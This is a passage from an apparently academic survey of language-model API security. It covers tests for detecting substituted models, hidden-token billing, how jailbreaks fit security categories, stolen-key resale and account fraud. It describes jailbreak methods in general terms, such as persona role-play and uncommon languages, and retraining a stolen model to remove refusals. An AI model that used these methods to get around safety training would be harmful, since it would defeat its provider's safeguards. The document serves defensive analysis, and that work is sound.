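If the tolerance ε is too small, the provider breaks the contract whenever it buys new chips, and if it is too large, the provider has room to cut corners. Quantization, which stores weights with less precision to save memory, is a borderline case that the formula accepts as long as the outputs shift by no more than ε. If a contract specifies neither a distance nor a tolerance, the formula gives no definite answer. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, looked at nine API providers and found that only two disclosed optimisations that change the output distribution.

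### Testing which model an API serves

Gao and colleagues turned the first condition into a two-sample statistical test that a customer can run. The test compares samples from the API with samples from a reference, such as the weights Meta published for its Llama models, to decide whether both sets could come from the same source.

In the main experiments, the auditor sends 25 prompts to both the API and the reference model and collects about ten answers per prompt from each. The test compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where their tokens match. It adds the average counts for pairs within each set and subtracts twice the average for pairs across the two sets. For example, if two reference answers match at 20 of 50 positions on average, two API answers at 22, and a reference answer and an API answer at 15, the result is 20 + 22 − 30 = 12. If the API served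 the reference model, all three averages would be about equal and the result would be close to zero. To learn how large a result could arise by chance, the auditor repeats the calculation with both sets drawn from the reference model.

In simulations with quantized and watermarked models (watermarks are statistical patterns that let a provider recognise its own text), the test had a median power, or probability of detecting a real difference, of 77.4%. It was much weaker at distinguishing full precision from the 16-bit precision that many providers use. It nearly always detected a completely different model but was less reliable with closely related ones. It distinguished the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 only 75% of the time when comparing characters instead of tokens, which is often necessary because APIs tend to return plain text.

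In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each one model at one provider. Although they accepted either full or 16-bit precision as correct, 11 endpoints deviated from Meta's weights. All four of Perplexity's failed, as did three of Amazon's four. On one task, Perplexity's version of the smallest model was about as far from Meta's as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. No audit cost more than a dollar. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that no tested provider saw the results before publication.

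Quantization, a watermark or an error in the sampling settings could each produce a deviation, so the result does not mean that all 11 endpoints, which belonged to five of the nine providers, secretly ran cheaper models. Any of these causes could still matter to a customer who chose a model because of its published test scores.

A later audit, *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), studied "shadow APIs", resellers that offer closed models in regions where the official service is unavailable and do not say how they obtain access. The researchers identified 17 such services used in 187 academic papers. They tested eight models at three of the services with a fingerprinting method, which sends chosen questions and finds the closest match in a collection of known models. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 (45.83%) matched a different model from the one advertised. Two resellers'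 versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 most closely resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

In a trial with known models, the fingerprinting method wrongly flagged 3% of honest endpoints, so chance alone is unlikely to explain 11 failures. It missed 5% of substitutions, while the equality test missed 18.67%. Cost-cutting does not explain all of the mismatches, because in four of the 11 cases the closest match was a larger or newer model than the customer had requested, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. Zhang and colleagues say that a match is evidence of which model is running, but not proof, and that it does not establish the operator's intent.

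Zhang and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through the official API, but only about 37% through each of the three resellers, even though the fingerprints at all three matched Gemini 2.5 Flash. They define "model provenance integrity" as the link between the advertised model and the one that handles the request, and that link may have been intact here. Under the formula from Zhou and colleagues, a drop that large would be a violation whatever the cause, which makes the formula the better standard for someone relying on medical answers.

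All these tests need a reference. A newer method, the rank-based uniformity test, takes one answer from the API and typically 100 from a local copy of the model. It then ranks the API's answer among the local ones by the probabilities the local model assigns them. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. *DiFR* (2025) explains that this test requires the reference model's probabilities, which equality testing does not. A customer of a reseller can use the official API as a reference for equality testing, as Zhang and colleagues did. A customer who buys a closed model directly from its developer has only the developer's earlier answers to compare against, and can use them to detect that the model has changed but not to check whether it was the promised one to begin with.

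A provider might also recognise the auditor's prompts and use the genuine model only for those. Prompts that resemble the customer's normal traffic are harder to recognise. A test also covers only the requests the auditor sends, whereas the formula covers every request in the workload.

### Tokens the customer cannot count

Customers can usually check the count of visible tokens by running the provider's tokenizer on the text. Reasoning models also write a long intermediate text before the answer. Some providers charge for this text but withhold it, partly to protect it from the distillation described earlier. Zhou and colleagues cite research finding that hidden tokens often outnumber the answer's tokens by more than ten to one.

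Suppose the shop receives a 200-token answer and a bill for 4,000 output tokens. It can confirm only the 200 tokens it received, and it would not have noticed if the provider had billed 4,400, because the length of the reasoning varies from question to question. At $10 per million tokens, those extra 400 tokens cost 0.4 cents, or $4,000 over a million questions. Response time gives only a rough check, since a busy server also responds slowly.

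A provider could inflate the bill in two ways, each violating a different part of the formula. It could report tokens that the model never produced, so that the charge no longer matches actual consumption. A perfect token counter would catch this. The provider could also make the model write useless extra reasoning, which the counter would miss because the count is accurate. In that case, the violation is that the distribution of complete outputs, including hidden text, no longer matches the contracted model's.

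Researchers have proposed several ways for a provider to prove what it did. One is to commit to the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates on the way to each token. TOPLOC does this with locality-sensitive hashes, which stay similar when the numbers are similar, because harmless rounding differences would completely change an ordinary hash. CoIn commits to the hidden tokens. It combines their fingerprints in a hash tree, in which one short value depends on every item, so an auditor can check a few items without seeing them all. It also checks whether the hidden text is relevant to the question, in case the provider padded it with filler. A third approach, the zero-knowledge proof, lets the provider prove mathematically that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the weights. The table relies largely on the comparison by Zhou and colleagues.

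| Method | What a successful check establishes | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Activation commitments (TOPLOC) | The agreed model, prompt and precision produced the output, allowing for rounding | Someone with the weights has to repeat the calculation |
| Token-count proofs (CoIn) | The billed hidden tokens exist and appear relevant | Detects up to 94.7% of cheating and cannot show which model wrote the tokens |
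| Zero-knowledge proofs (zkLLM) | The output follows from weights that the provider committed to in advance | Up to 15 minutes per proof, for models of up to 13 billion parameters |

None of these methods covers everything. CoIn comes closest to checking the bill, but a provider could satisfy it with a cheaper model that writes plausible reasoning. A zero-knowledge proof is the strongest evidence about the calculation, but someone trustworthy still has to confirm that the committed weights belong to the advertised model. Attestation, which identifies the code a protected server has loaded, could help confirm this.

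Fifteen minutes is too long for a customer to wait for an answer, but an auditor would not need to check every answer. If the provider had to commit to all its answers before the auditor checked a random 1% of them, a provider that falsified 1,000 answers would have less than one chance in 20,000 of escaping detection, assuming each check was reliable. The harder problem is that all three methods need the provider's cooperation, as do the hardware and cryptographic protections for prompts. Equality testing doesn't need it, but it cannot verify a bill. Zhou and colleagues also compared seven groups of standards and regulations, including the EU AI Act and NIST's risk management framework, and found that none requires providers to let customers verify the model or the token count.

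### Whether substitution and overbilling are security problems

One can reasonably object that a provider who serves the wrong model or pads the bill has committed fraud, which is a matter for courts and consumer regulators rather than security engineers. The provider hasn't broken into anything, since it owns the servers and is entitled to change what runs on them. Similarly, if a petrol station sells less fuel than its pump displays, drivers complain to the trading standards office.

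The objection is often right about the remedy, but fraud depends on intent, which the customer's measurements do not reveal. A reseller may have swapped the model, an intruder may have changed the gateway's routing, or an engineer may have loaded the wrong weights. The customer sees the same deviation in all three cases and needs the same test to detect it. Legal action also requires evidence. Trading standards offices can act against the petrol station because inspectors can measure what comes out of the pump, but a bill for hidden tokens provides no evidence.

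Confidential computing already treats the provider as a possible adversary, since it exists largely to keep providers from reading their customers' data. It would be odd to distrust a provider with prompts but trust its report of which model it ran and how many tokens it processed. Yet research is lopsided in this way. Of the 50 defences that Zhou and colleagues reviewed, 20 protect against the provider or an intermediary, but only two of the 70 attack and measurement studies are mainly about providers that misreport what they serve.

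The objection is strongest where the contract is vague. If the terms let a provider change the model behind a product name whenever it likes, detecting a change does not prove a violation. A statistical test can show that two distributions differ, but the customer and the provider must agree in writing on which one the customer is paying for.

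## Whether misuse and jailbreaks fit any of the four categories

Customers, like providers, can break the agreement. Suppose a customer wants working malware, which the provider's policy forbids and its model is trained not to write. The customer rewords the request until the model complies. The customer has used a valid key, paid the bill, and left the model's weights and everyone else's data alone. Frameworks disagree about which security category, if any, the jailbreak fits.

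Vassilev and colleagues give two general reasons why such rewording works. First, a model learns both to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, and an attacker can set these aims against each other, for instance by having the model play a character who never refuses. Second, the model's general training lets it understand some forms of input, such as uncommon languages, that its safety training hardly covered, and an attacker can write the request in one of these forms. Both methods require only the ability to send text.

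### The argument for a gap

The argument that the four categories are incomplete has four premises:

1. The user is authenticated and entitled to call the API.
2. The user neither alters nor obtains any weights, secrets or other users' data.
3. The service stays up.
4. The user has nevertheless breached the provider's security policy.

If all four are true, someone has breached security without violating authentication, confidentiality, integrity or availability. One such case is enough to prove the list incomplete, even though many other jailbreaks do fit a category. For example, a jailbreak that makes the furniture shop's assistant print its secret system prompt violates confidentiality.

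The premise about availability is the least controversial. A jailbreak uses about as much computation as any other request of the same length, though an attacker who automates the search for a working prompt may send many requests. The other three premises face serious objections.

### Access to the API and permission to use it

An account does not entitle its holder to everything a system can do. A bank teller can log in properly and still have no right to approve a loan. Similarly, the customer was entitled to call the model but not to use it to write malware, so the jailbreak was a failure of authorization. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz take this view, classifying the bypassing of safety training as elevation of privilege.

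This objection may correctly describe what went wrong, but it doesn't show that the four categories cover the failure, because they include authentication but not authorization. Authentication worked, since the gateway correctly identified the customer. The objection is a better argument for STRIDE, which has a separate threat for authorization, than for the four categories.

Refusals also work differently from permissions. A permission check looks up what an account may do and gives the same answer every time. A model's refusal depends on how it interprets the text, and usually not on the account. If a provider gave vetted security researchers answers that it withheld from everyone else, a jailbreak that gave an ordinary customer those answers would be almost literally privilege escalation. But when a provider forbids malware to everyone, no account has the privilege that the attacker supposedly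 gained.

In the case study by Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, two defences reduced the success rate of direct jailbreaks from 70% to 10%. That is a large improvement for a chatbot, but a company would consider its file permissions broken if they failed one time in ten.

### Whether the model has lost integrity

It matters less that the user altered nothing if integrity also requires a system to work as intended. The jailbreak changed no files, but it made the model act against its provider's objectives. This looks like an integrity violation under Vassilev and colleagues' definition, and Zhou and colleagues classify jailbreaks under behavioural integrity.

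Vassilev and colleagues divide attacks by a system's own user into those that enable misuse, invade privacy or violate integrity. They classify jailbreaks as misuse rather than integrity violations. Their example of an integrity violation is a user who manipulates an agent's tools, perhaps to run commands on the database behind it.

One possible reason for the division is that integrity violations harm people who rely on the system. Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers can exploit users' trust in a model's output. A shop customer who receives a false returns policy has been misled in this way. The customer who wanted malware, however, got what they asked for, and the eventual victims may never have used the model. This explanation is an inference, and the wording of both definitions still fits a jailbreak.

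Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) develop the integrity view much further in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*. They argue that confidentiality, integrity and availability are still the most meaningful way to describe both safety (unintentional harm) and security (harm by malicious people). They classify jailbreaks under integrity.

They combine the three properties in a security game, a standard device in cryptography that defines security by how rarely an attacker can win. The game specifies the attacker's powers, such as seeing the weights, adding training data or querying the model. The attacker chooses a prompt and some context, and the model produces a result. A test, φ, examines the prompt, context and result together and returns 1 if the result is valid, meaning correct, useful and harmless, and 0 otherwise. The attacker wins if φ returns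 0, unless a second test, ψ, rules the win out as trivial. A win would be trivial if, for example, the attacker trained the model to say that elephants can fly and then asked it whether they can.

Since models also fail without an attacker, Villa and colleagues subtract a baseline:

Advantage = P(attacker wins) − (1 − p)

Here p is the guaranteed probability of a valid result when whoever chooses the prompt has no access to the model. Suppose p is 99%, and an attacker who has studied the model gets invalid results 31% of the time. The attacker's advantage is 31% − 1% = 30%. A system is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can get an advantage above some small limit.

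Taken literally, the baseline definition has the odd effect of counting a widely known jailbreak as ordinary unreliability, which lowers p, rather than as part of an attacker's advantage. This is because the guarantee has to hold however someone chooses the prompt, and anyone can copy a published jailbreak without access to the model.

The game covers all three properties because φ can reject a result that leaks a secret, gives a wrong answer or fails to help a legitimate user. This gives jailbreaks a definite place, but whoever defines φ must make the difficult decisions. Villa and colleagues say that φ depends on the application and is "not implementable", meaning that no program can compute it. They also note that, without regulation, the model's provider is in a unique position to decide what counts as true and ethical. A provider that includes its whole usage policy in φ makes every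 forbidden answer a security failure by definition.

The game shows that one can extend the classical properties to cover jailbreaks, but not that doing so is informative. A leaked password and malware both make φ return 0, so an investigator still has to find out which occurred. The framework allows φ to be split into separate tests, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, but choosing those tests raises the classification problem again.

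### Usage rules and security policy

Someone who pays for illegal goods by bank transfer breaks the bank's terms, and the bank may close the account, but the bank's security has not failed. One could say the same of the customer who wanted malware. On this view, the customer broke the provider's acceptable use rule, and the matter belongs to lawyers and perhaps the police.

But security has always depended on the owner's rules. Howard and Longstaff call a result unauthorized if the owner or administrator has not approved it. The jailbreak also differs from the bank transfer because the customer defeated a mechanism the provider had built to enforce its rule. Vassilev and colleagues make defeating such a mechanism the test for misuse.

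Their test does not depend on what the user planned, so it covers trivial and dangerous cases alike. If the furniture shop's system prompt tells the assistant not to discuss competitors, a customer who persuades it to compare sofa prices has also got around a technical restriction. Classifying a case as misuse means that a safeguard failed, but someone still has to judge how serious the failure was.

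Harm can also occur when no safeguard fails. *AI Security Map* (Kato, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) separates the condition of an AI system from its effects on people. It lists confidentiality, integrity, availability and six other system elements, including accuracy and controllability, and identifies 36 kinds of negative impact on users, non-users, society and providers. Compromising a system element can cause these impacts, but so can abusing one that is working properly.

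Kato and colleagues state that misuse can cause harm even when a system has all the elements it should have. For AI-written emails that trick people into giving up confidential information, they list availability and accuracy as the abused elements, since the criminal benefits from a service that is running and writes well. However, they list jailbreaks as a cause of unethical output when integrity is compromised, so their work supports the argument for a gap in the case of fraud but not jailbreaks.

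Even for fraud, the map shows only that harm can occur while the security properties hold. Calling that harm a security breach requires accepting the broad view of AI security that Kato and colleagues adopt. Their countermeasures suggest why the distinction matters. For the fraudulent emails, they recommend encryption, anonymization and several ways of protecting training data, none of which would stop someone from typing a card number into a fake payment page.

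The map also does not guarantee consistent classification. In a basic trial, Kato and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4.1 the map and a news article about the misuse of AI for cyber attacks. The model listed integrity, availability, trustworthiness and accuracy as the relevant system elements, but the map's own entry for cyber attacks does not include integrity or trustworthiness, either as compromised or as abused. One article is not enough to measure reliability, but the result suggests that a classifier can easily treat misuse as a failure of the system.

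### Proposals for additional properties

Some researchers accept that the classical properties are too narrow and add new ones. *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (Aydin, 2025) proposes trust and autonomy. Trust means justified confidence in the claims an AI system makes, supported by traceable sources and independent checks. Autonomy means that people keep their own judgement when the system helps them make decisions.

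Aydin argues that input through legitimate channels can corrupt a model's reasoning without violating any access control, which is close to the argument for a gap. But the two new properties, trust and autonomy, mainly protect people who rely on AI systems. If a jailbroken model writes malware that works as described, the model's claims are accurate and the customer's judgement is unimpaired, so neither property is violated. The properties are better suited to invented citations or manipulative advice.

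The supporting experiments also reveal little about how serious jailbreaks are. Aydin ran 12,180 trials on seven AI architectures and sorted the weaknesses into seven groups. The closest to jailbreaks was role confusion, in which a model adopts a persona and ignores its usual limits. These attacks had a median success rate of 21.7%, yet Aydin gives role confusion an inherent risk of zero. The formula rescales the seven scores so that the lowest is always zero, so this score means only that role confusion ranked lowest of the seven.

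*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, adds contextual security to the three classical properties for AI agents. Contextual security requires the instructions, documents and other material that guide an agent to stay aligned with the user's task. The idea comes from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which the norms of a situation determine whether information may pass from one party to another. For example, a patient may expect a doctor to share test results with a specialist but not with an employer.

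Contextual security fits indirect prompt injection, because an outsider diverts the agent from what its user wanted. It does not cover a user who wants something harmful, since an agent that faithfully carries out a scammer's instructions meets the requirement as Kim and colleagues define it. The definition could also require the agent to follow the provider's rules, but the property would then largely duplicate the misuse category.

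### What the classification changes

How a provider classifies an incident is likely to affect who responds to it and which defence the provider funds. The responders in this table follow from what each classification treats as the fault; the frameworks do not prescribe them.

| Classification | Where the fault lies | Who responds first | Control the provider buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of integrity | The model's behaviour | Model training team | Safety training, adversarial testing |
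| Failure of authorization | Rules about who may use which abilities | Access management team | Identity checks, different levels of access, limits on tools |
| Misuse violation | A safeguard that a user got around | Abuse team | Filters, monitoring, account bans |
| Breach of usage terms | The customer's conduct | Legal and fraud teams | Account investigations, contract enforcement |
| Loss of confidentiality | Protection of the weights | Security incident team | Better protection for the weight store |

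A sensible provider would combine several of these controls against an ordinary jailbreak. Vassilev and colleagues recommend safety training, detection of harmful exchanges, monitoring and bans. The choice of category matters more in the three cases below.

Fraud can rely on answers that a model is permitted to give. For example, a scammer might ask a model for a polite message telling furniture customers that their delivery payment failed and they need to re-enter their card details. Real shops send such messages, so the model has good reason to write one. The scammer then adds a link to a fake payment page and sends the message to thousands of people.

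The model worked as intended and the swindler did not bypass any safeguard, so neither the misuse category nor elevation of privilege applies. In Villa and colleagues' game, φ examines only the prompt, context and result. None of these reveals the plan, so φ would probably accept the message. Kato and colleagues' taxonomy covers the case as abuse of a working system. The case is the clearest example of harm outside all four categories, but it is also the one most naturally described as a user breaking a rule while the provider's security held.

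If the provider treated the fraud as an integrity failure, it might train the model to refuse to write payment reminders. That would inconvenience honest shops and barely slow down a swindler who can write the messages without the model. The provider's fraud team would do better to look for suspicious patterns across accounts, though the email company and the victims' banks can see more of the crime. The old categories work well for describing what happened to the victims. The swindler impersonated the shop, which is a failure of authentication, and obtained card numbers without any right to them.

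A provider might hire a tester to find jailbreaks, and the tester might use the dishonest customer's prompt to get the model to write malware. This would not breach policy, because the provider asked for the attempt, and the result would not be unauthorized under Howard and Longstaff's definition. The model would still have failed to refuse, and the training team would need to know.

The authorization view doesn't fit this case well. The tester had permission, so it is hard to say what privilege they gained, although the model behaved exactly as it did for the customer. The provider could build the permission into the system by switching off refusals for the tester's account, but that would leave no refusals to test. The result fits better under integrity, as a weakness in the model, and φ would reject the malware no matter who requested it.

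The provider should therefore count the jailbreak in its test results but not in its statistics on attacks. It also has to record the tester's permission where the abuse team can find it, or automatic monitoring may close the account. A tester who sells the malware has gone beyond that permission, even though the exchange with the model is the same.

A thief copies a provider's weights and retrains the copy so that it no longer refuses requests. Vassilev and colleagues call this fine-tuning circumvention and note that it requires the ability to modify the model, which an ordinary API customer may not have. The theft violates confidentiality, and the thief is not an entitled user, so this case does not support the argument that the four categories leave a gap.

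A loss of confidentiality accounts for how the thief got the model but not for what is wrong with using it to write malware, since someone could retrain an openly published model in the same way without stealing anything. Integrity doesn't help much either, because the thief altered only the copy. The provider's original is intact and still refuses customers' requests for malware. In the security game, retraining a model to write malware and then asking it to do so looks like a trivial win of the kind that ψ is meant to exclude. The incident is best recorded twice, as a loss of confidentiality when the thief copies the weights and as misuse when the thief removes the restrictions.

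The provider's security team can investigate the theft, but its abuse team has no control over the copy. Before the theft, the provider could have left dangerous material out of the training data or tried to make the model unlearn it. Vassilev and colleagues list both measures but warn that removing the material may make a model worse at detecting harmful content, and that attackers have recovered information that models had supposedly unlearned. After the theft, people outside the company do much of the work. Software makers, for example, can use AI tools to find and fix the flaws that the thief's malware would exploit.

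## Stolen keys and false accounts at the model API

The customer who talked a model into writing malware used their own account. Other attackers use a stranger's account or open many accounts under false names, and in both cases the provider's gateway receives a valid key and forwards the request.

The check at a model API is narrower than authentication as the ITU defines it. It confirms that a request carries a secret the provider issued to an account, but not who sent the request or whether the same person controls other accounts.

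### What a valid key proves

Microsoft described such a check in a lawsuit over its Azure OpenAI Service, through which it sells access to OpenAI's models. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), a customer's software can authenticate either by putting an API key, a string of 52 random letters and numbers, in the header of every request or by sending a token from Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service. Keys are the default for most Azure services.

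Nobody can guess such a key. Even with 36 possible characters, 52 positions allow about 10⁸¹ combinations. But an API key is a bearer credential, which means the gateway treats anyone who holds it as the customer. A copied key also keeps working for its owner, so the furniture shop's assistant keeps answering questions and the shop's programmers may not notice the theft.

Keys leak when programmers leave them in code they publish, and thieves have tools that search for them. Intruders also take keys from private systems. Microsoft advises customers to use Entra ID for production systems, or to monitor who has access to their keys and replace the keys regularly.

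### The trade in stolen access

In May 2024, Brucato (2024) described in *LLMjacking* an attack observed by his employer, the security company Sysdig. Intruders exploited a known flaw in a web application, copied the owner's cloud credentials and used them to target ten hosted model services. Sysdig concluded that the intruders meant to sell the access to other criminals while the account owner paid for it.

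Sysdig's follow-up that September, *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking*, reported a tenfold rise in model requests during July. Sysdig sells protection against such attacks and could count only what it observed, so the figure is weak evidence about the size of the whole trade. Its description of the buyers is more informative. According to CyberInsider, many of the attacks came from countries such as Russia, where the big model companies restrict access, and most of the prompts were for role-playing, so much of the demand apparently came from people who wanted an ordinary chatbot.

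In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using customers' API keys to generate forbidden images. It sued in December and named four defendants in the amended complaint of February 2025. ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services* reported from the original complaint that the thieves had scraped the keys from public websites. In the amended complaint, however, Microsoft alleges systematic theft from several customers and says the exact method is unknown.

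The complaint alleges that the defendants offered users a simple program for requesting images. The program sent each request to a reverse proxy, a server that relays traffic. The proxy forwarded the request to Microsoft with a stolen key and returned the image, so users did not have to find keys or write code. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, into creators of the tools, providers who supplied access, and end users. The users allegedly produced thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent.

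The complaint, which presents only one party's allegations, alleges that all seven end users gained unlawful access. Three of them did not appear to generate anything that Microsoft's terms forbid, so their alleged conduct was theft of service without a misuse violation. The other four allegedly did both. An ordinary jailbreak, by contrast, violates the rules on misuse but involves no theft. A provider that classified all seven cases only as misuse would therefore fail to record the theft, which is the only violation alleged against the first three.

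### Endpoints with no authentication

By the winter of 2025–26, sellers were also looking for model servers that needed no key. For *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) of Pillar Security, which sells AI security products, ran honeypots (decoy systems that record attacks) imitating exposed AI servers. They report 35,000 attack sessions, or 972 a day. The full version of their report gives the period as 40 days, which would make the average 875 a day, while 972 a day fits a period of 36 days.

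Cohen and Fogel describe a supply chain with three parts. Bots scan the internet for exposed servers. Within two to eight hours on average, a second group of machines tests which models a server runs and how good the answers are. An online marketplace then sells access to more than 30 model providers at discounts of 40% to 60%. They attribute the testing and the marketplace to one operator, but the 35,000 sessions came from several groups. By late January, 60% of the traffic belonged to a separate campaign to find connections between models and company systems.

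Security companies use the word "LLMjacking" for both stolen keys and open endpoints, although they are different failures. A thief with a stolen key authenticates as the key's owner, who can respond by revoking it. An open endpoint requires no credentials, so the attacker impersonates no one and the owner has no key to revoke. The owner has to require authentication or block access from the internet instead. Because the honeypots imitated exposed servers, their figures also don't measure how common key theft is.

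Some endpoints have to stay open to the public. The furniture shop wants strangers to question its assistant without logging in, and its server attaches the shop's key to each request. Anyone can therefore spend the shop's money without seeing the key. Cohen and Fogel found attackers exploiting customer-support chatbots that had neither authentication nor rate limits. For services that must remain public, they recommend rate limits, usage caps and monitoring of visitors' behaviour.

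### How one gateway library exposed many keys

A gateway library lets a developer use models from several companies without writing separate code for each API. LiteLLM is one of the most popular, and NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* describes it as a gateway to hundreds of models. LiteLLM needs a key for each commercial provider the developer uses.

On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public index of Python packages. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to a publishing token that leaked through Trivy, a security scanner that attackers had already compromised. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) also names Trivy, which the project ran in its release process, as the suspected source.

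The malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords and the contents of environment variables, where programs often keep their API keys. It sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. The security company Integrity360 reported that, in the second version, the malware ran whenever any Python program started, even one that did not use LiteLLM.

Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, PyPI says two hours and 32 minutes, and NHS Digital gives times almost three hours apart. PyPI's figure is more credible than LiteLLM's because PyPI carried out the quarantine and did not receive its first user report until 79 minutes after the upload.

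PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. Some may be repeat downloads by automated systems, and not every machine held valuable keys, so the count doesn't measure the number of victims. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations were set to fetch the latest version. LiteLLM's official container image, which packages the gateway with everything it needs, specified fixed versions and was unaffected. Developers can also set their installer to ignore anything published in the past three days, which would have avoided both malicious versions but can delay an urgent security fix.

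Authentication did not stop the attack because the attackers had a valid token. PyPI accepted the upload, as a model provider would accept a key that the malware had copied. The leak of one secret (a loss of confidentiality) allowed the attackers to corrupt a package (a loss of integrity), which then leaked many more secrets. PyPI warns that this cycle can continue as long as the malware finds useful credentials.

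A shared gateway increases the number of keys an intruder can steal in one break-in. Suppose a company has ten applications, each with keys for two of six providers. An intruder who breaks into one application gets two keys. If all ten applications use a shared gateway, an intruder who breaks into it gets the keys for all six providers. The gateway also leaves the company with fewer copies of its keys to protect and lets it replace them in one place. A gateway can therefore still be a good idea, but it needs much better protection than an ordinary application.

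### One operator behind many accounts

One person or company can operate many accounts, the reverse of a shared gateway, where many people use one account. Anthropic's distillation allegations, which describe 24,000 fraudulent accounts, are an example. Each account can have its own valid key and send a modest number of unremarkable requests. Authentication can show that two requests came from the same account, but not that two accounts have the same owner. This is not spoofing in the usual sense, because the operator invents customers instead of impersonating existing ones.

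The evidence of false accounts is in the links between them, such as shared network addresses, shared devices and many registrations within a few days. Researchers have little real data to study. As Lee explains, a provider that published its confirmed attacks would reveal how many had got through and show attackers what its detectors look for.

Lee therefore simulated the traffic for his September 2026 study. A simulated distillation campaign has 12 accounts on average, far fewer than Anthropic reported. The accounts behave like ordinary customers before starting systematic extraction. If the provider suspends some of them, a skilled operator moves their work to the others. The detector scores each session using the session itself, the account's activity over the previous seven days, and signals such as how many accounts share a device.

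He measured the detector by the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious sessions that are flagged. Flagging more sessions raises recall but usually lowers precision. The area is the average precision over all levels of recall, so a perfect detector scores 1. Random guessing scores about the share of malicious sessions in the data.

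Lee scored the same detector against three sets of labels.

| Labels | Sessions labelled malicious | Score |
|---|---|---|
| True labels, which only the simulator knows | 3.22% | 0.993 |
| Labels that investigators confirmed, often weeks later | 0.70% | 0.609 |
| Labels an operations team would have, with delays and errors | 1.47% | 0.313 |

In Lee's detailed results, 322 of 10,000 sessions are truly malicious. If the provider accepts false alarms on 1% of the harmless sessions, the detector finds 320 of the malicious ones and raises 97 false alarms. But the operations team has only 147 sessions labelled malicious, and some of those labels are wrong. Using these labels and the same 1% allowance, the team would count 56 successes and 99 false alarms. Nearly all of those 99 would be malicious sessions that nobody had caught, because the detector ranks truly malicious sessions so highly, and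 a manager who trusted the labels might switch off a good detector.

The score of 0.993 is optimistic because Lee chose the simulated attackers' habits, and the detector partly learned the rules he had built into the simulation. He leaves open how much this circularity matters. The size of the gap also depends on the delays and errors he assumed. For distillation, he assumed the provider would eventually label only 10% of sessions, with a median delay of 90 days.

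The detector also judges sessions individually and does not work out which accounts belong to the same campaign, which Lee leaves for later research. When identifying the type of attack with the simplest decision rule, it almost never labelled a session as distillation. A better rule raised its F1 score for distillation (which combines precision and recall, with 1 the best) from 0 to 0.65, but lowered its score for abuse of stolen credentials from 0.45 to 0.34. A provider that adjusts its detector to catch coordinated accounts may therefore miss more stolen keys.

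### What each defence can stop

The table compares four defences. Its entries are inferences from how the attacks work.

| Defence | Stolen key | Open endpoint | Compromised gateway | Coordinated accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived credentials | Limit how long a copy works | No effect without authentication | Limit later use, but active malware can copy new ones | No effect, since each account gets its own |
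| Spending limits | Cap the loss | Cap the loss if the owner measures use | Cap the loss at each provider | Little effect if the operator can open more accounts |
| Identity checks at registration | No effect, since the account is genuine | No effect | No effect | Make false accounts harder to open |
| Cross-account detection | Can reveal one proxy using several customers' keys | No accounts to compare | Can reveal later use of the stolen keys | Can link the accounts |

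Short-lived credentials help most when nobody notices a theft. PyPI warns that an attacker can keep a long-lived token and use it much later. Its Trusted Publishers system instead lets approved build services upload packages with tokens that soon expire, and LiteLLM adopted it after the attack.

A spending limit on each account restricts what a thief can spend with one stolen key, but it doesn't stop an operator who controls thousands of accounts. If the limit is $100 a month, an operator with 24,000 accounts can still spend $2.4 million a month. Lowering the limit would hinder honest customers long before it stopped the operator.

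Identity checks work better against false accounts than against stolen keys. Microsoft requires Azure customers to give accurate names, locations and contact details, and admits only eligible customers to the Azure OpenAI Service. The people it sued allegedly avoided these checks by using the keys of companies that had already passed them. Microsoft also lets some trusted customers relax its content filters, so a thief with one of their keys might face weaker safeguards than an ordinary customer.

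Cross-account detection is the only one of the four that could help with both stolen keys and coordinated accounts. In Microsoft's case, requests made with several unrelated customers' keys passed through the same proxy service. But honest customers can look coordinated too, because colleagues may share an office connection and a legitimate gateway may relay requests for thousands of customers. A provider that suspends accounts on such evidence alone will lock out some honest customers.

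## Authority at agent tool interfaces

Even if a provider could identify the person behind every account and key, that would not settle what a request to an AI agent may cause, because text from someone with no account can influence which actions the model chooses. In a bank, where permissions depend on identity, the same information would almost settle what a request may do.

### How an agent calls a tool

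An agent repeats the cycle that the shop's assistant used to look up the late sofa. The model requests a tool and the application returns the result, until the task is done. Kim and colleagues distinguish retrieval tools, which collect information, from execution tools, which change something, such as by sending an email or running a command. An agent's model can choose each step as it goes, based on everything in the context, including earlier results, whereas in most software a programmer decides the order of the steps in advance.

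Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format for connecting models to other software. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that monthly downloads of MCP software kits recently passed 400 million, after growing fourfold in the year. Automated systems often download the same kit repeatedly, so the figure does not measure how many agents use MCP.

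Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes two programs. An MCP server offers tools, such as a search of the furniture shop's orders. An MCP client is the part of the agent's application that connects to the server. A call goes as follows:

1. The client asks the server what tools it has. The server returns each tool's name, a description in plain language and the inputs it accepts.
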